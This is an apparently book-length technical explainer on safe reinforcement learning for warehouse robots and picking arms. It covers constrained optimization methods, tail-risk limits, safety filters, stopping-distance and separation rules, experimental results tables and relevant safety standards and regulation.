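In the simulation, a car earned reward for driving fast and close behind another car whose speed varied at random. It had to stay more than 2 metres back throughout a four-second period. The researchers trained each method five times, with required probabilities of 90 and 99.9 per cent for keeping this distance. The combined method met both requirements without regular oscillation. The integral method roughly met them but oscillated at 90 per cent. Proportional control missed both, whether its weight was 12 or 80. With a weight of 12, it earned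 the most reward by following too closely.

The same researchers then tested a trained policy on a wheeled robot. The robot had to follow a straight line at 0.3 metres per second, with a 99 per cent probability of staying at least 10 centimetres from a second robot over ten seconds. In two of the five scenarios, the researchers steered the second robot to block the first or run into it. The first robot avoided a collision every time and kept the required gap most of the time. However, it would take 299 runs without a breach of the gap to support the 99 per cent probability with 95 per cent confidence. The second robot also transmitted its movements to the first, which a worker stepping out from behind a rack would not do.

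### Checking each update in advance

The basic loop responds to a violation only after it has happened. *Constrained policy optimization*, which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, tries to predict violations before changing the policy. It uses trips made by the current policy π_k to estimate the safety cost of a slightly different policy π, and accepts only updates for which

$$J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[A_C(s,a)\bigr] \le d$$

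Here A_C is the *cost advantage*, the extra future safety cost of an action compared with the current policy's average choice. The estimate is accurate only for small policy changes, so a second condition keeps the new policy close to the old one.

According to Zhang and colleagues, this method can go wrong because the sample of trips may be unrepresentative, and because it replaces curved functions with simpler approximations and solves the resulting equations only roughly. In practice, it often needs extra recovery steps after breaking the limit. The theory caps the violation in each update, but the cap has (1 − γ)² in its denominator. A γ of 0.99 multiplies the cap by 10,000, which makes the guarantee nearly useless for a limit of one collision in 5,000 trips.

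Their own method, FOCOPS, first calculates how likely each action would be under the ideal update and then trains the network to match. The ideal update makes actions with a high reward advantage A more likely and those with a high cost advantage less likely:

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) \propto \pi_k(a \mid s)\,\exp\left(\frac{A(s,a) - \nu A_C(s,a)}{\beta}\right)$$

The number β controls how sharply the policy changes, and ν is again a multiplier that rises when the measured cost is above the limit and falls when it is below.

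"First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space" compared its method, FOCOPS, with constrained policy optimization and two plain Lagrangian methods on six simulated walking, running and swimming robots. Each robot earned reward for moving, but its speed limit was half the speed it reached without one. The table gives averages from ten training runs for each method on each robot.

| Method | Robots over the limit | Largest excess | Reward, humanoid | Reward, two-legged walker |
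|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian, PPO | 1 of 6 | 0.8% | 471 | 2,074 |
| Lagrangian, TRPO | 4 of 6 | 17% | 4,062 | 1,153 |
| Constrained policy optimization | 0 of 6 | none | 3,953 | 1,040 |
| FOCOPS | 2 of 6 | 3% | 4,530 | 2,486 |

Constrained policy optimization was the only method to stay under every limit, and it earned low rewards on several robots as a result. FOCOPS earned the highest reward on five of the six robots while staying very close to the limit. Exceeding a speed limit by 3 per cent on average is probably tolerable. But the constraint applies to the total over an episode, so a robot could satisfy it by speeding and then slowing down, which would be unacceptable near people.

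### Spreading the limit over single decisions

Chow and colleagues divide the limit for a whole trip into small allowances for individual decisions. They start from a *baseline* policy that already meets the limit and calculate how much of the limit it leaves unused. If the baseline is the careful policy, it uses 0.0001 of the permitted 0.0002 collisions per trip. Dividing the remaining 0.0001 equally among the 800 decisions of an 80-second trip allows each decision to raise the predicted number of collisions by about one eight-millionth.

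A critic, Q_C, predicts the safety cost that will follow each action. In every state s, the new action a may exceed the baseline action a_B by no more than the allowance ε:

$$Q_C(s, a) - Q_C(s, a_B) \le \varepsilon$$

One way to enforce a safety limit is with a *Lyapunov function*, which control engineers use to prove that a system stays stable. Here the function is an upper estimate of the safety cost still to come. It starts no higher than the limit, and each step's cost plus the expected next estimate must not exceed the current estimate. If this holds at every step, the expected total safety cost stays within the limit.

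One version of the method corrects the network's weights after each update, and the paper shows that this is very close to constrained policy optimization. Another adds a final layer to the network that makes the smallest change to each proposed action that satisfies the inequality. This layer resembles the independent safety filters described later, but it depends on a learned critic, so it is only as reliable as the critic's predictions. Both versions can learn from trips made by older policies, which constrained policy optimization can't easily do.

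The researchers tested their approach on a simulated wheeled robot with a laser scanner, which had to reach indoor goals 5 to 10 metres away without a map. Each collision added a safety cost based on the robot's speed, as a measure of impact energy, and the total was limited to 100. The robot could therefore touch a wall gently but not ram it. A trip succeeded if the robot reached its goal before the total cost reached the limit.

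The Lyapunov methods succeeded more often than the Lagrangian one, whose robot tended to zigzag and collide more. Yet every method finished training with an average cost above the limit. The researchers blame errors in the learned predictions, randomness in the task and, in part, a limit that was too strict. In a larger building with goals up to 15 metres away, all the methods succeeded less often, but the Lyapunov methods still outperformed the others.

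They then ran one of the policies on a real Fetch robot in an ordinary office with narrow corridors and people walking about. The robot covered 500 metres in 12 tasks, each repeated five times. It avoided fixed obstacles and people, and sometimes stopped when it couldn't find a clear path. It also wobbled in a way it hadn't in simulation, probably because its wheels slipped. Even 60 trips without a collision would be consistent with a true collision rate of one in 20 trips.

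### Limiting the worst trips

A limit on average impact energy can allow rare, severe impacts. Suppose policy A causes a 2-joule touch on every trip, while policy B causes a 200-joule impact on one trip in 100. Both average 2 joules per trip, so any limit on the average that allows A also allows B.

*Conditional value at risk* is the average cost over the worst share ε of trips. Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, write it as

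$$\text{CVaR}_\varepsilon(Z) = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\int_{1-\varepsilon}^{1} F_Z^{-1}(\tau)\,d\tau$$

where Z is the cost of a trip and F_Z⁻¹(τ) is the cost that a fraction τ of trips don't exceed. For the worst 5 per cent of trips, policy A still scores 2 joules, but policy B scores 40. A limit of 10 joules would allow A and rule out B. If the cost is only ever 0 or 1, a tail-risk limit adds little. The tote robot's limit of one collision in 5,000 trips is the same as a limit of 0.02 on the worst 1 per cent.

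Keswani and colleagues train a critic to predict the whole distribution of future costs, not just the average. The critic's estimate of the worst outcomes helps shape the policy, but the multiplier depends on the actual costs of the worst recent episodes, because a critic that underestimates the danger early in training would keep the penalty too low. They also prove that the error in the tail estimate can be as large as the critic's typical error divided by √ε, where ε is the fraction of trips in the tail. For the worst 1 per cent of trips, the error can be ten times the typical error, so the rarest harms are the hardest to limit accurately.

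Their recent paper compares six methods on Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks for testing safe learning. The researchers trained each method on ten tasks, with five training runs for each. Six tasks limited the speed of a moving robot and four involved navigation. The safety cost counted events such as entering an unsafe area, hitting an obstacle or going too fast, with a limit of 25 per episode.

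| How the method sets the multiplier | Learning algorithm | Tasks with average cost over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian | SAC | 4 of 10 |
| Lagrangian | TD3 | 2 of 10 |
| Feedback control | SAC | 3 of 10 |
| Feedback control | TD3 | 5 of 10 |
| Tail risk predicted by the critic | WCSAC | 1 of 10 |
| Tail risk of recent episodes | SL-SAC, the paper's own method | 0 of 10 |

The feedback methods use proportional and integral terms, plus a term for how fast the cost is changing. They were meant to be steadier than the Lagrangian methods, but here they exceeded the limit more often, in 8 of 20 cases compared with 6.

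Tail-risk methods did well partly because of how success was measured. A method that holds its average cost at exactly 25 will land slightly above the limit about half the time by chance, while one that holds its worst episodes at 25 will have a lower average and pass easily. Giving the other methods a limit of 15 might have closed much of the gap. SL-SAC was also more cautious than necessary on the four navigation tasks, which are the closest to warehouse driving. On each of them, another method earned more reward while staying within the limit.

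The same paper reports a harder test in a driving simulator with random roads and traffic. The limit was 0.1 collisions or departures from the road per episode, or about one in ten trips. None of the methods met it. This limit was 500 times looser than one collision in 5,000 trips, though driving in traffic is a different task from carrying totes.

### Is a constraint only a penalty with a learned weight?

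In one sense, a constraint is still a penalty. With λ fixed at 2,222, the tote robot's Lagrangian is a reward function with a collision penalty of 2,222 points. A designer who guessed that number could skip the loop that adjusts λ. The same objection applies to FOCOPS and the Lyapunov layer, which use more complicated mathematics but also contain multipliers.

But no fixed penalty reliably produces one collision in 5,000 trips in this example. The fast policy scores higher when the penalty is just below 2,222, and the careful policy scores higher when it is just above. At exactly 2,222, every mixture of the two scores the same, so the score doesn't steer training towards one fast trip in nine. The multiplier method reaches that mixture only because the training loop keeps measuring collisions and adjusting the multiplier in response.

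A constraint also still holds when the rest of the reward changes. Suppose the warehouse doubles the delivery bonus and the time cost for its busy season but forgets to raise the collision penalty from 2,222. The fast policy now earns 8 points per trip and the careful one 4, before collision penalties. The fast policy scores higher even after penalties, so retraining raises collisions to five times the limit. Under a constraint, retraining would raise the multiplier to 4,444 and keep the same mixture of the two policies.

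Lei, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Quadruped Collaborative Transportation in Narrow Environments via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare penalties and constraints directly. Two simulated four-legged robots, joined by the load they carried, had to pass through a gate 1.5 metres wide. Two methods treated collisions and poor coordination as penalties. The others put a limit on their combined cost. In some of these, the software also searched for the best way to divide the limit between the robots, since a robot with a larger share can move more boldly and take the lead. Each method had 30 test runs:

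| Method | Collided | Arrived safely in time |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties, one shared policy | 90% | 10% |
| Penalties, separate policies | 83% | 17% |
| Limit divided equally, separate policies | 7% | 53% |
| Limit divided by search, one shared policy | 0% | 7% |
| Limit divided by search, separate policies | 0% | 100% |

The constrained methods were clearly safer, but the researchers report only one set of penalty weights, and the penalty looks weak. The robot team earned 1 point for every step that brought it closer to the goal and lost 5 for each sensor point in contact, so 100 steps of progress would offset 20 steps of contact at one point. The experiment shows that constraints beat this particular penalty, but not that they beat a well-chosen one.

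Two of the three constrained methods also performed the task poorly. The method that divided the limit by search and shared one policy prevented every collision, but its robots nearly always ran out of time. The best method had no collisions in 30 runs, which is consistent with a true collision rate of up to 9.5 per cent. Lei and colleagues also had two real Go2 robots carry a 1.2-metre load through a gate, a corridor with a corner and a field of obstacles, using a motion-capture system to track their positions. The robots got through, but the paper gives no success rates for these runs.

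The practical advantage of a constraint is that people can discuss the number. Zhang and colleagues argue that constraints are a more natural way to state safety requirements than penalties, whose size is hard to get right. A warehouse manager can have an opinion about one collision in 5,000 trips but probably not about 2,222 points. Still, somebody has to choose the limit, and a bad choice has familiar results:

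| Limit on collisions | Multiplier | Best behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 trips | 0 | Fast on every trip |
| 1 in 5,000 trips | 2,222 | Fast on one trip in nine, careful on the rest |
| 1 in 20,000 jobs | 20,000 | Careful on half the jobs, declines the other half |
| None | 20,000 or more | Declines every job |

If the limit is one collision in 500 trips, the fast policy already meets it, so the multiplier falls to zero and the robot is again rewarded only for speed. Unlike a penalty, a constraint gives the robot no incentive to be safer than the limit requires. A designer can use both, with a modest fixed penalty for each collision and a limit on the total.

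The final multiplier is also a useful check on the limit. By the earlier estimate, 2,222 points are worth about $62 of robot time, so if the average collision costs more than that, the limit is too loose.

### Choosing what to count

How well a safety limit works depends on the quantity it caps. The navigation experiment capped total impact energy, but a cap of 200 joules allows either a hundred 2-joule touches or one 200-joule impact. Separate limits on the number of contacts and the energy of the hardest one would distinguish these cases. Picking arms need a different measure, such as how much they disturb the items around their target.

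Costs that build up on every trip, such as energy use, pose another problem. In *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a warehouse vehicle that should use as little battery as possible while having at least a stated probability of reaching a loading dock without hitting workers. They argue that neither a weighted sum nor a limit on total cost expresses this goal well. A battery limit that is too low may make the dock unreachable, and one that is too high wastes energy.

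In simulations of moving and flying robots, tail-risk limits made the robots so cautious that they often failed to reach the goal. Limits on average cost worked much better. A tail-risk limit suits rare events such as collisions, but here the limit was on energy, which every trip uses, so the robots were always close to it. However, the comparison put all the constrained methods at a disadvantage, because the researchers set each cost limit to the average that their own method had achieved.

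Their alternative lets the designer set the required probability of arriving safely. With this set to 50 per cent in the main tests, the robots arrived safely in roughly 78 to 94 per cent of attempts. The setting therefore influences the rate of safe arrival but doesn't determine it exactly, and the researchers say the estimate behind it is not a guaranteed bound. On a simulated hopping robot, raising the setting to between 80 and 100 per cent increased the running cost sharply and improved arrivals only slightly.

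Violations during training do no harm in a simulator, but they matter a great deal if the robot keeps learning at work. Chow and colleagues note that engineers often put half-trained navigation policies on real robots to collect more data. If a policy is trained entirely in simulation, its limit applies only to simulated collisions. Even if the policy collided only once in 5,000 trips during training, it would take about 15,000 collision-free trips to confirm that the rate is no higher on the real floor.

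## Safety checks outside the learned policy

In a warehouse where robots complete 5,000 trips an hour, a limit of one collision per 5,000 trips allows one collision an hour. A policy can meet that limit even when a robot is about to hit someone. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) requires the robot to avoid every failure state with probability 1, which is stricter than any limit on an average.

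Training alone can't establish that for a neural network that meets new situations every day. Engineers can instead add a *safety filter*, a component outside the policy that checks each proposed action. The tote robot makes ten decisions a second, and each one would go through the same loop:

1. The policy proposes a speed and a steering angle.
2. The filter predicts where that action would take the robot, and whether the robot could still avoid a collision from there.
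3. If it could, the action goes to the motors unchanged. If it couldn't, the filter alters the action or replaces it with a stop.

The prediction has to cover more than the next tenth of a second, because a collision can become unavoidable long before contact. A robot two metres from a rack cannot avoid hitting it if it is moving too fast to stop in that distance and has no room to swerve. Oh and colleagues therefore define the safe set as the states from which some behaviour can avoid failure forever, and their filter keeps the robot inside that set.

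### Stopping distance

A robot keeps its old speed for a moment while its sensors, computer and brakes respond, and then it slows down. With a reaction time $t_r$ and steady braking at $a$, the distance it needs from speed $v$ is

$$d = v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A robot that reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 1 m/s² travels 0.7 metres (0.2 + 0.5) before stopping from 1 m/s and 2.4 metres (0.4 + 2) from 2 m/s, so doubling the speed more than triples the stopping distance. Braking twice as hard would cut the 2.4 metres to 1.4, but might throw the load off.

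The reaction time has to include the wait for the next check. At ten checks a second, a person who steps out just after one check can go unnoticed for a tenth of a second, which is half of a 0.2-second reaction time.

In practice the filter starts from a clear distance $D$ and needs the highest speed that fits it. Setting $d = D$ and solving the quadratic gives

$$v_{\max} = -a\,t_r + \sqrt{a^2 t_r^2 + 2aD}$$

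$D$ is the distance the sensors have confirmed as empty, minus their measurement error. If a rack blocks the view, the confirmed distance ends at the rack. When $D$ is 0.7 metres, the formula gives −0.2 + √1.44, which is the expected 1 metre per second.

### Stopping before a person arrives

The formula assumes a stationary obstacle, but a person can walk towards the robot while it brakes. *Speed and separation monitoring* allows for this by keeping the robot far enough from people, or slow enough, that it would stop before anyone could reach it. *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022) applies the rule to robot arms. It assumes that no part of a person moves faster than 2 metres per second, a figure from ISO 13855, a standard on where to place safeguards around machines.

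The robot takes $t_r + v/a$ seconds to stop. If a person can approach at speed $v_h$ during all of that time, the separation it needs is

$$S = v_h\left(t_r + \frac{v}{a}\right) + v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

From 1 metre per second, the tote robot takes 1.2 seconds to stop. The person covers 2.4 metres in that time and the robot 0.7, so they need to be 3.1 metres apart. From 2 metres per second the figure is 6.8 metres. Solving for $v$ again gives the speeds in the last column:

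| Clear distance | Top speed towards a fixed obstacle | Top speed towards a person |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 m | 0.72 m/s | 0 |
| 1.0 m | 1.23 m/s | 0.26 m/s |
| 2.4 m | 2.00 m/s | 0.77 m/s |
| 3.1 m | 2.30 m/s | 1.00 m/s |
| 6.8 m | 3.49 m/s | 2.00 m/s |

Within 0.4 metres the robot has to stand still, because a person can cover that distance during the reaction time alone.

The rule is expensive at blind corners. If somebody could step out from behind a rack one metre ahead, the robot may pass at only 0.26 metres per second, about a fifth of the speed it could use if nothing there could move. A warehouse can buy back some of that time with sensors that see round the corner, or by keeping people out of the aisle. (Where one planner controls every robot on the floor, it can also rule out collisions between robots in advance, and the filter then mainly has to deal with people and fallen stock.)

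The rule doesn't prevent someone from walking into the robot after it has stopped. It also doesn't suit an arm that has to touch people or goods, because such an arm needs a limit on force instead of distance.

### Blocking, adjusting or stopping

Filters differ in how they predict danger and how they respond to it. A *mask* removes unsafe actions from a list before the policy chooses. If the tote robot can pick from 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 metres per second and a person stands 3.1 metres ahead, the mask removes the two fastest speeds. A mask is easy to understand and check, but it needs a finite list of actions and a rule that identifies the unsafe ones in every state. The list grows quickly when a robot controls its wheels, arm and gripper together, because every combination needs an entry. The list should always include stopping, and earlier checks must ensure that stopping is still safe.

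A *control barrier function* suits robots that can choose any speed and direction. It is a formula $h$ that is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the boundary, and the filter limits how fast it may fall:

$$\nabla h(\mathbf{q}) \cdot \mathbf{v} \;\ge\; -\alpha\,h(\mathbf{q})$$

Here q is the robot's position, v its velocity, ∇h the direction in which h rises fastest, and α a positive number the designer picks. Near a single fixed obstacle, h can be the gap to its surface. The condition then limits the robot's approach speed to α times the gap. With α = 0.5 per second, the limit is 1 metre per second when the gap is 2 metres, and 0.1 metres per second when the gap is 0.2 metres.

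If the proposed velocity breaks the condition, the filter finds the nearest one that satisfies it. With one obstacle to consider, it doesn't even have to search. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, use this formula:

$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{safe}} = \mathbf{v} + \frac{-\alpha h - \nabla h \cdot \mathbf{v}}{\lVert \nabla h \rVert^2}\,\nabla h$$

Suppose a robot is two metres from a rack, and its policy proposes moving at 1.5 metres per second towards the rack and 0.5 metres per second sideways. The limit on the approach speed is 1 metre per second, so the filter reduces the forward speed to 1 metre per second and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. The robot slows down and moves past the rack instead of stopping.

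This version assumes that a robot can change its velocity instantly, so the designer has to choose an α that suits the robot's brakes. With α = 1, the filter would allow the tote robot to travel at 2 metres per second when it is two metres from the rack. The robot needs 2.4 metres to stop from that speed, so it would hit the rack at about 0.9 metres per second. When a person is approaching, the gap shrinks even if the robot is stationary. If the person walks at 2 metres per second and α is 0.5, the condition requires the robot to back away once the gap is under four metres, possibly into something behind it.

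A *reachability check* calculates everywhere the robot and the person could be until the robot has stopped, and requires that the two regions don't overlap. In Thumm and Althoff's design, the policy proposes a new target for the arm's joints every 0.2 seconds. Every 4 milliseconds, a safety filter plans one more short movement towards the target, followed by a complete stop. It encloses the arm and the person in capsules (cylinders with rounded ends) large enough to contain every movement either could make in that time. If none of the arm's capsules touch the person's, the arm makes the movement. Otherwise, it carries out the stop that the filter verified one step earlier.

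The guarantee follows by induction. The arm starts stationary, which is safe, and makes a move only if a verified stop can follow it. It therefore always has a safe stop available, even if the policy is untrained and proposes random targets.

Each filter needs different information:

| Filter | About the robot | About the surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Mask | A finite list of actions and where each one leads | Which outcomes are unsafe |
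| Control barrier function | How commands change its position, and how hard it can brake | Where obstacles are, and how fast they are moving |
| Reachability check | A verified way to stop, and how closely it follows its planned path | Where people are, to within a known error, and their top speed |

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey of such methods, states that no provable guarantee is possible without this information, which leaves only unproven methods.

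### An arm beside a worker

Thumm and Althoff tested their filter on a simulated six-jointed arm mounted on a table. A simulated person, animated from recordings of real human movement, walked up to the table and worked with a wrench. The researchers trained one policy with the filter and one without, each for 6,000 episodes.

In one task, the arm had to reach random positions. The unfiltered policy had a dangerous collision in about 20 per cent of episodes, and the filtered policy had none. Both reached their goals in about 65 per cent of episodes. About 10 per cent of the filtered policy's episodes ended when the person walked into the stationary arm, and the remaining 25 per cent ran out of time, mostly because the person blocked the way.

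In the other task, the person stood on the shortest path to the goal. The unfiltered policy collided in almost every episode during the first half of training and in about a quarter of episodes later on, and it never learned to get around the person. A crash ended the episode, so the unfiltered arm rarely got far enough to explore the space beyond the person. The filtered policy learned to get around the person without a dangerous collision. Neither a large collision penalty nor more frequent decisions helped the unfiltered policy.

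This approach is practical for arms because they stop quickly. A joint turning at 2 radians per second, the top speed in the experiment, stops in about 0.2 seconds at the filter's hardest braking. A person can move 0.4 metres in that time, compared with 2.4 metres in the time the tote robot takes to stop from 1 metre per second. Arms can therefore work much closer to people than loaded vehicles can.

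But the proof assumes that people move no faster than 2 metres per second, and a running person exceeds that. The filter also needs the positions of the person's joints to within a known error. Thumm and Althoff suggest measuring them with a motion-capture system, which few packing stations have. They say that light curtains would also work, but the robot would have to move more cautiously. The simulated person repeated a single recorded routine with small changes in position and timing, and the researchers left tests on real arms for later.

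### A mobile robot and a forklift

In the warehouse experiment in *Progress Constraints for Reinforcement Learning in Behavior Trees* (Rietz, Kartašev and colleagues, 2026), a small simulated robot with an arm and a suction cup had to collect and deliver items while a larger forklift drove around the same floor. The researchers had no model of the forklift's movements, so their filter had to learn what was dangerous.

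A *behaviour tree* selected the robot's next action. It is a fixed set of conditions and subtasks that the software checks in order at every step. If the robot was not safe from the forklift, the tree triggered an emergency stop. If the robot was safe but not holding the item, it had to go and pick the item up. Reinforcement learning trained a separate policy for each of the moving, grasping and placing subtasks.

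The trouble with separate policies is that one can undo another's work. A policy rewarded only for moving towards the goal has no reason to keep hold of the box, and if the box falls, the tree sends the robot back to pick it up. Rietz and colleagues prevented this with a mask over the robot's 6,250 possible actions. It blocked any action that a trained network, Q, expected to break a condition that the robot had already met, either now or later:

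$$Q(x, u) = \min\Bigl[\,l(x),\; \max_{u'} Q(x', u')\Bigr]$$

Here l(x) is positive while the condition holds in state x, and x′ is the state that follows action u. The minimum selects the worst moment still to come, and the maximum assumes that the robot acts as well as it can from then on. In a simpler test with a slippery slope above a forbidden area, a mask of this kind learned to keep the robot off the slope, although the slope itself was not forbidden.

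The researchers then ran the combined policies for 1,000 episodes in an arrangement they had not trained on:

| Training | Mask on in the test? | Delivered the item | Ran out of time | Lost the item | Too close to the forklift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | No | 78% | 3% | 54.6% | 37.7% |
| No mask | Yes | 44% | 31% | 0.2% | 34.4% |
| Penalty for broken conditions | No | 83% | 1% | 13.8% | 43.5% |
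| Penalty for broken conditions | Yes | 82% | 1% | 1.1% | 27.3% |
| Mask on | Yes | 93% | 0% | 0% | 19.3% |

The last two columns give the share of episodes in which the robot broke the condition at least once. Training with the mask gave the best result in every column. But the robot still came too close to the forklift in nearly one episode in five, so a learned mask doesn't guarantee that the robot will meet a safety condition. The mask worked perfectly for holding the item, which depends on the robot's own suction cup, but much less well for avoiding the forklift, which moves independently. Rietz and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not have collected enough data to train these networks well. A stopping-distance check using the forklift's top speed would be cruder, but it wouldn't depend on which situations appeared in the training data.

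Adding the mask after training almost eliminated lost items but cut deliveries from 78 to 44 per cent, because the policies had learned to use actions that the mask then blocked. For example, a policy trained to place items might have learned to drop them from too high, and would run out of time once that action was blocked.

### Should the filter be on during training?

The forklift results support training with the filter on, and Oh and colleagues prove that doing so need not reduce performance in the long run. A perfect filter changes an action only if that action would take the robot out of the safe set. A safe policy therefore behaves the same with or without the filter, and every other policy becomes safe, so the best return with the filter on equals the best return of any safe policy.

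Real filters aren't perfect. For example, a filter that accepts an action only if the robot can stop in a straight line afterwards will also block actions that would be safe if the robot swerved, which slows the robot down.

Oh and colleagues tested a safety filter on a simulated wheeled robot that had to either reach a goal among pillars or circle as fast as possible inside four walls. Before allowing an action, the filter simulated it, followed by a learned fallback manoeuvre, and checked that the robot stopped safely. In five training runs per task, the robot never hit a pillar or crossed a wall, and its final return was at least as high as that of the unfiltered methods. A faster filter, which used a network's estimate of safety instead of a simulated stop, allowed some violations. On real hardware, the simulated check could fail if the simulator were inaccurate.

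Another reason to train with the filter is to reduce *chattering*, where the robot jerks back and forth at a safety boundary. This can happen when a policy trained without the filter keeps proposing the same forbidden action and the filter keeps blocking it. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, studied chattering on a small drone flying a figure of eight. They made the permitted area 5 per cent smaller than the figure, so the drone could not follow its path exactly without leaving that area. Their filter used a model of the drone to plan a safe path 20 steps ahead.

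In simulation, drones trained without the filter scored 200 out of 250 when the researchers switched it on afterwards. Those trained with it scored 214 and flew more smoothly. They broke a limit on 0.22 per cent of training steps, compared with 82.8 per cent without the filter. Each training step took about five times as long with the filter, but the drones needed a tenth as many steps to reach 80 per cent of their final score. In tests on a real drone, training with the filter raised the score from 264 to 316, although a simple penalty for breaking the limits did nearly as well, at 312.

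The argument against using the filter during training is that the policy can come to depend on it. If the filter prevents every crash, the policy gets no data on crashes and no incentive to avoid them. With a speed-only reward, the tote robot could learn to drive straight at people and rely on the filter to brake, because the only penalty would be lost time. It could then hit someone if a sensor failed.

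Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both measured this dependence by switching the filter off. Yang and colleagues used a simulated robot that had to cross a small area full of obstacles, in 1,000 random layouts:

| Training | Result with filter | Result without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Drone, no filter | 200 points | 222 points |
| Drone, filter and a small correction penalty | 214 points | 31 points |
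| Drone, filter and a correction penalty ten times as large | 211 points | 211 points |
| Navigation, no filter | not reported | 51.4% success |
| Navigation, filter only | 98.8% success | 38.7% success |
| Navigation, safety reward only | not reported | 91.9% success |
| Navigation, filter and safety reward | 99.0% success | 92.7% success |

A navigation policy trained with only the filter did worse after its removal than one that had never had a filter. The cure in both experiments was to subtract points whenever the filter had to step in. The drone lost points in proportion to the square of the correction:

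$$r' = r - \alpha\,\lVert \mathbf{u}_{\text{proposed}} - \mathbf{u}_{\text{safe}} \rVert^2$$

Here α is the weight of the penalty, and the two u's are the proposed and corrected actions. The robot is penalized before any collision occurs, and more heavily for more dangerous proposals. The same formula would discourage the tote robot from relying on the filter to brake. For the drone, a weight of 1 was too small to prevent dependence on the filter, but a weight of 10 was enough to maintain its score.

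Yang and colleagues suggest removing the safety filter after training because a humanoid robot has little computing power to spare and its noisy estimates of its own position make a filter unreliable. Without a filter, their real humanoid walked around obstacles even when its operator's commands would have steered it into them, and it climbed steps 30 centimetres high.

The case for removing the safety filter from warehouse robots is weak. In the navigation test, switching it off raised failures from 1 per cent to 7.3 per cent, even for the best policy. Every drone policy broke its limits without the filter. Some kept their scores because the score measured only how closely the drone followed its path. A stopping-distance check takes a few lines of arithmetic, so a wheeled robot gains almost nothing by leaving it out. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also argues for using the same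 filter in training and in operation, so that the policy learns tactics that seldom need correcting.

### When no action is safe

Suppose the tote robot is travelling at 2 metres per second and needs 2.4 metres to stop when a worker steps out 1.5 metres ahead, with racks on both sides. A mask would remove every action, and a barrier function would find no safe velocity. Braking is still well worth doing because it would reduce the impact speed to about 1.3 metres per second, but a filter that only separates safe actions from unsafe ones cannot rank it above the other unsafe actions.

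Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, a paper from MIT and Amazon, train a filter that covers this case. One network predicts the worst harm that will follow an action, with anything above zero counting as a violation. A second network corrects the policy's proposals, and training minimises

$$\lVert \mathbf{a}_{\text{executed}} - \mathbf{a}_{\text{proposed}} \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\bigl[\,Q_h(s, \mathbf{a}_{\text{executed}}) + \delta\,\bigr]_+$$

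where Q_h is the predicted harm, δ a safety margin and λ a large weight. The brackets count only positive values. If a safe action exists, the second term can fall to zero and the filter looks for the smallest correction that achieves this. If none exists, the large weight pushes the filter towards the action with the least predicted harm.

Zhang and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints that had to keep clear of a person. While walking, it had a safety rate of 99.95 per cent and kept 97 per cent of the return it earned without a filter. It learned to give up its balance and fall away from the person when pushed hard, although its reward did not specify this behaviour. They also demonstrated the policies on a real humanoid. They describe the predicted harm as a learned estimate, not a formal certificate. A safety rate of 99.95 per cent means one failure in 2,000,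 so in a warehouse this filter would make more sense on top of a simple stopping rule than in place of one.

### What the rules require of the machine

Safety rules apply to the finished machine, whatever reward its designers used. The main standard for mobile warehouse robots is ISO 3691-4 (ISO, 2023), which sets safety requirements for driverless industrial trucks and the means of verifying them. The second and current edition, from June 2023, covers braking, speed control, the detection of people and emergency stops, among other things. Its scope explicitly includes autonomous mobile robots as well as older automated guided vehicles, so a truck with a learned policy falls under the same standard as one with hand-written rules.

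ISO 10218 is the equivalent for industrial robot arms. Its current edition, from 2025, has one part for the robot and another for the complete installation around it. Thumm and Althoff took their speed and separation rule from a 2021 draft of the first part, so anyone who copies their design should check the rule against the final text.

Following standards is a common way to show that a machine complies with the law, though standards aren't laws themselves. The European Union's 2023 Machinery Regulation is due to replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. As adopted, the regulation requires an outside body to assess systems that perform a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning.

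This gives manufacturers a legal reason to keep the policy separate from the filter. If a conventional filter with its own sensors stops the robot in front of people, the learned policy isn't performing the safety function. The manufacturer may need the outside assessment if the filter is itself a neural network, as in *FAITH* or the forklift experiment. It is less clear whether "self-evolving" covers a network that stops learning before the robot leaves the factory.

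## Picking and sorting arms: speed against damage

A delivery robot's reward can treat every contact as a failure, but a picking arm has to touch the goods it moves. Its reward therefore has to distinguish a firm grip from a crushing one, often for products the arm has never handled.

### How speed damages goods

Many warehouse arms lift packages with suction cups. If the cups hold a package from above with force $F$ and the arm accelerates sideways, only friction stops the package from sliding off. The highest acceleration the grip can withstand is roughly

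$$a_{\max} = \mu\left(\frac{F}{m} - g\right)$$

where m is the package's mass, g is gravity (9.8 m/s²) and μ is the friction coefficient between cup and package. With a force of 60 newtons and a μ of 0.5, the arm can accelerate a 2-kilogram package at about 10 m/s², but a 4-kilogram one at only 2.6 m/s².

A one-metre move from rest to rest takes 0.63 seconds at the higher acceleration and 1.24 seconds at the lower one. An arm trained only for speed therefore saves 0.6 seconds by moving the heavy package as fast as the light one, unless dropping it loses more time than that. Tall packages are harder to hold. *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2025) uses package height to predict failed picks at Amazon, because height is related to the package's momentum and can affect the sideways force on the cups.

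Suction can also pull boxes apart, and it can crease a book if the cups hold only the cover. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes an Amazon robot that avoids this by holding items between two paddles with built-in conveyor belts. It pushes goods into crowded fabric shelves, using a thin aluminium plank to make room. The target is 300 items an hour, or 12 seconds each.

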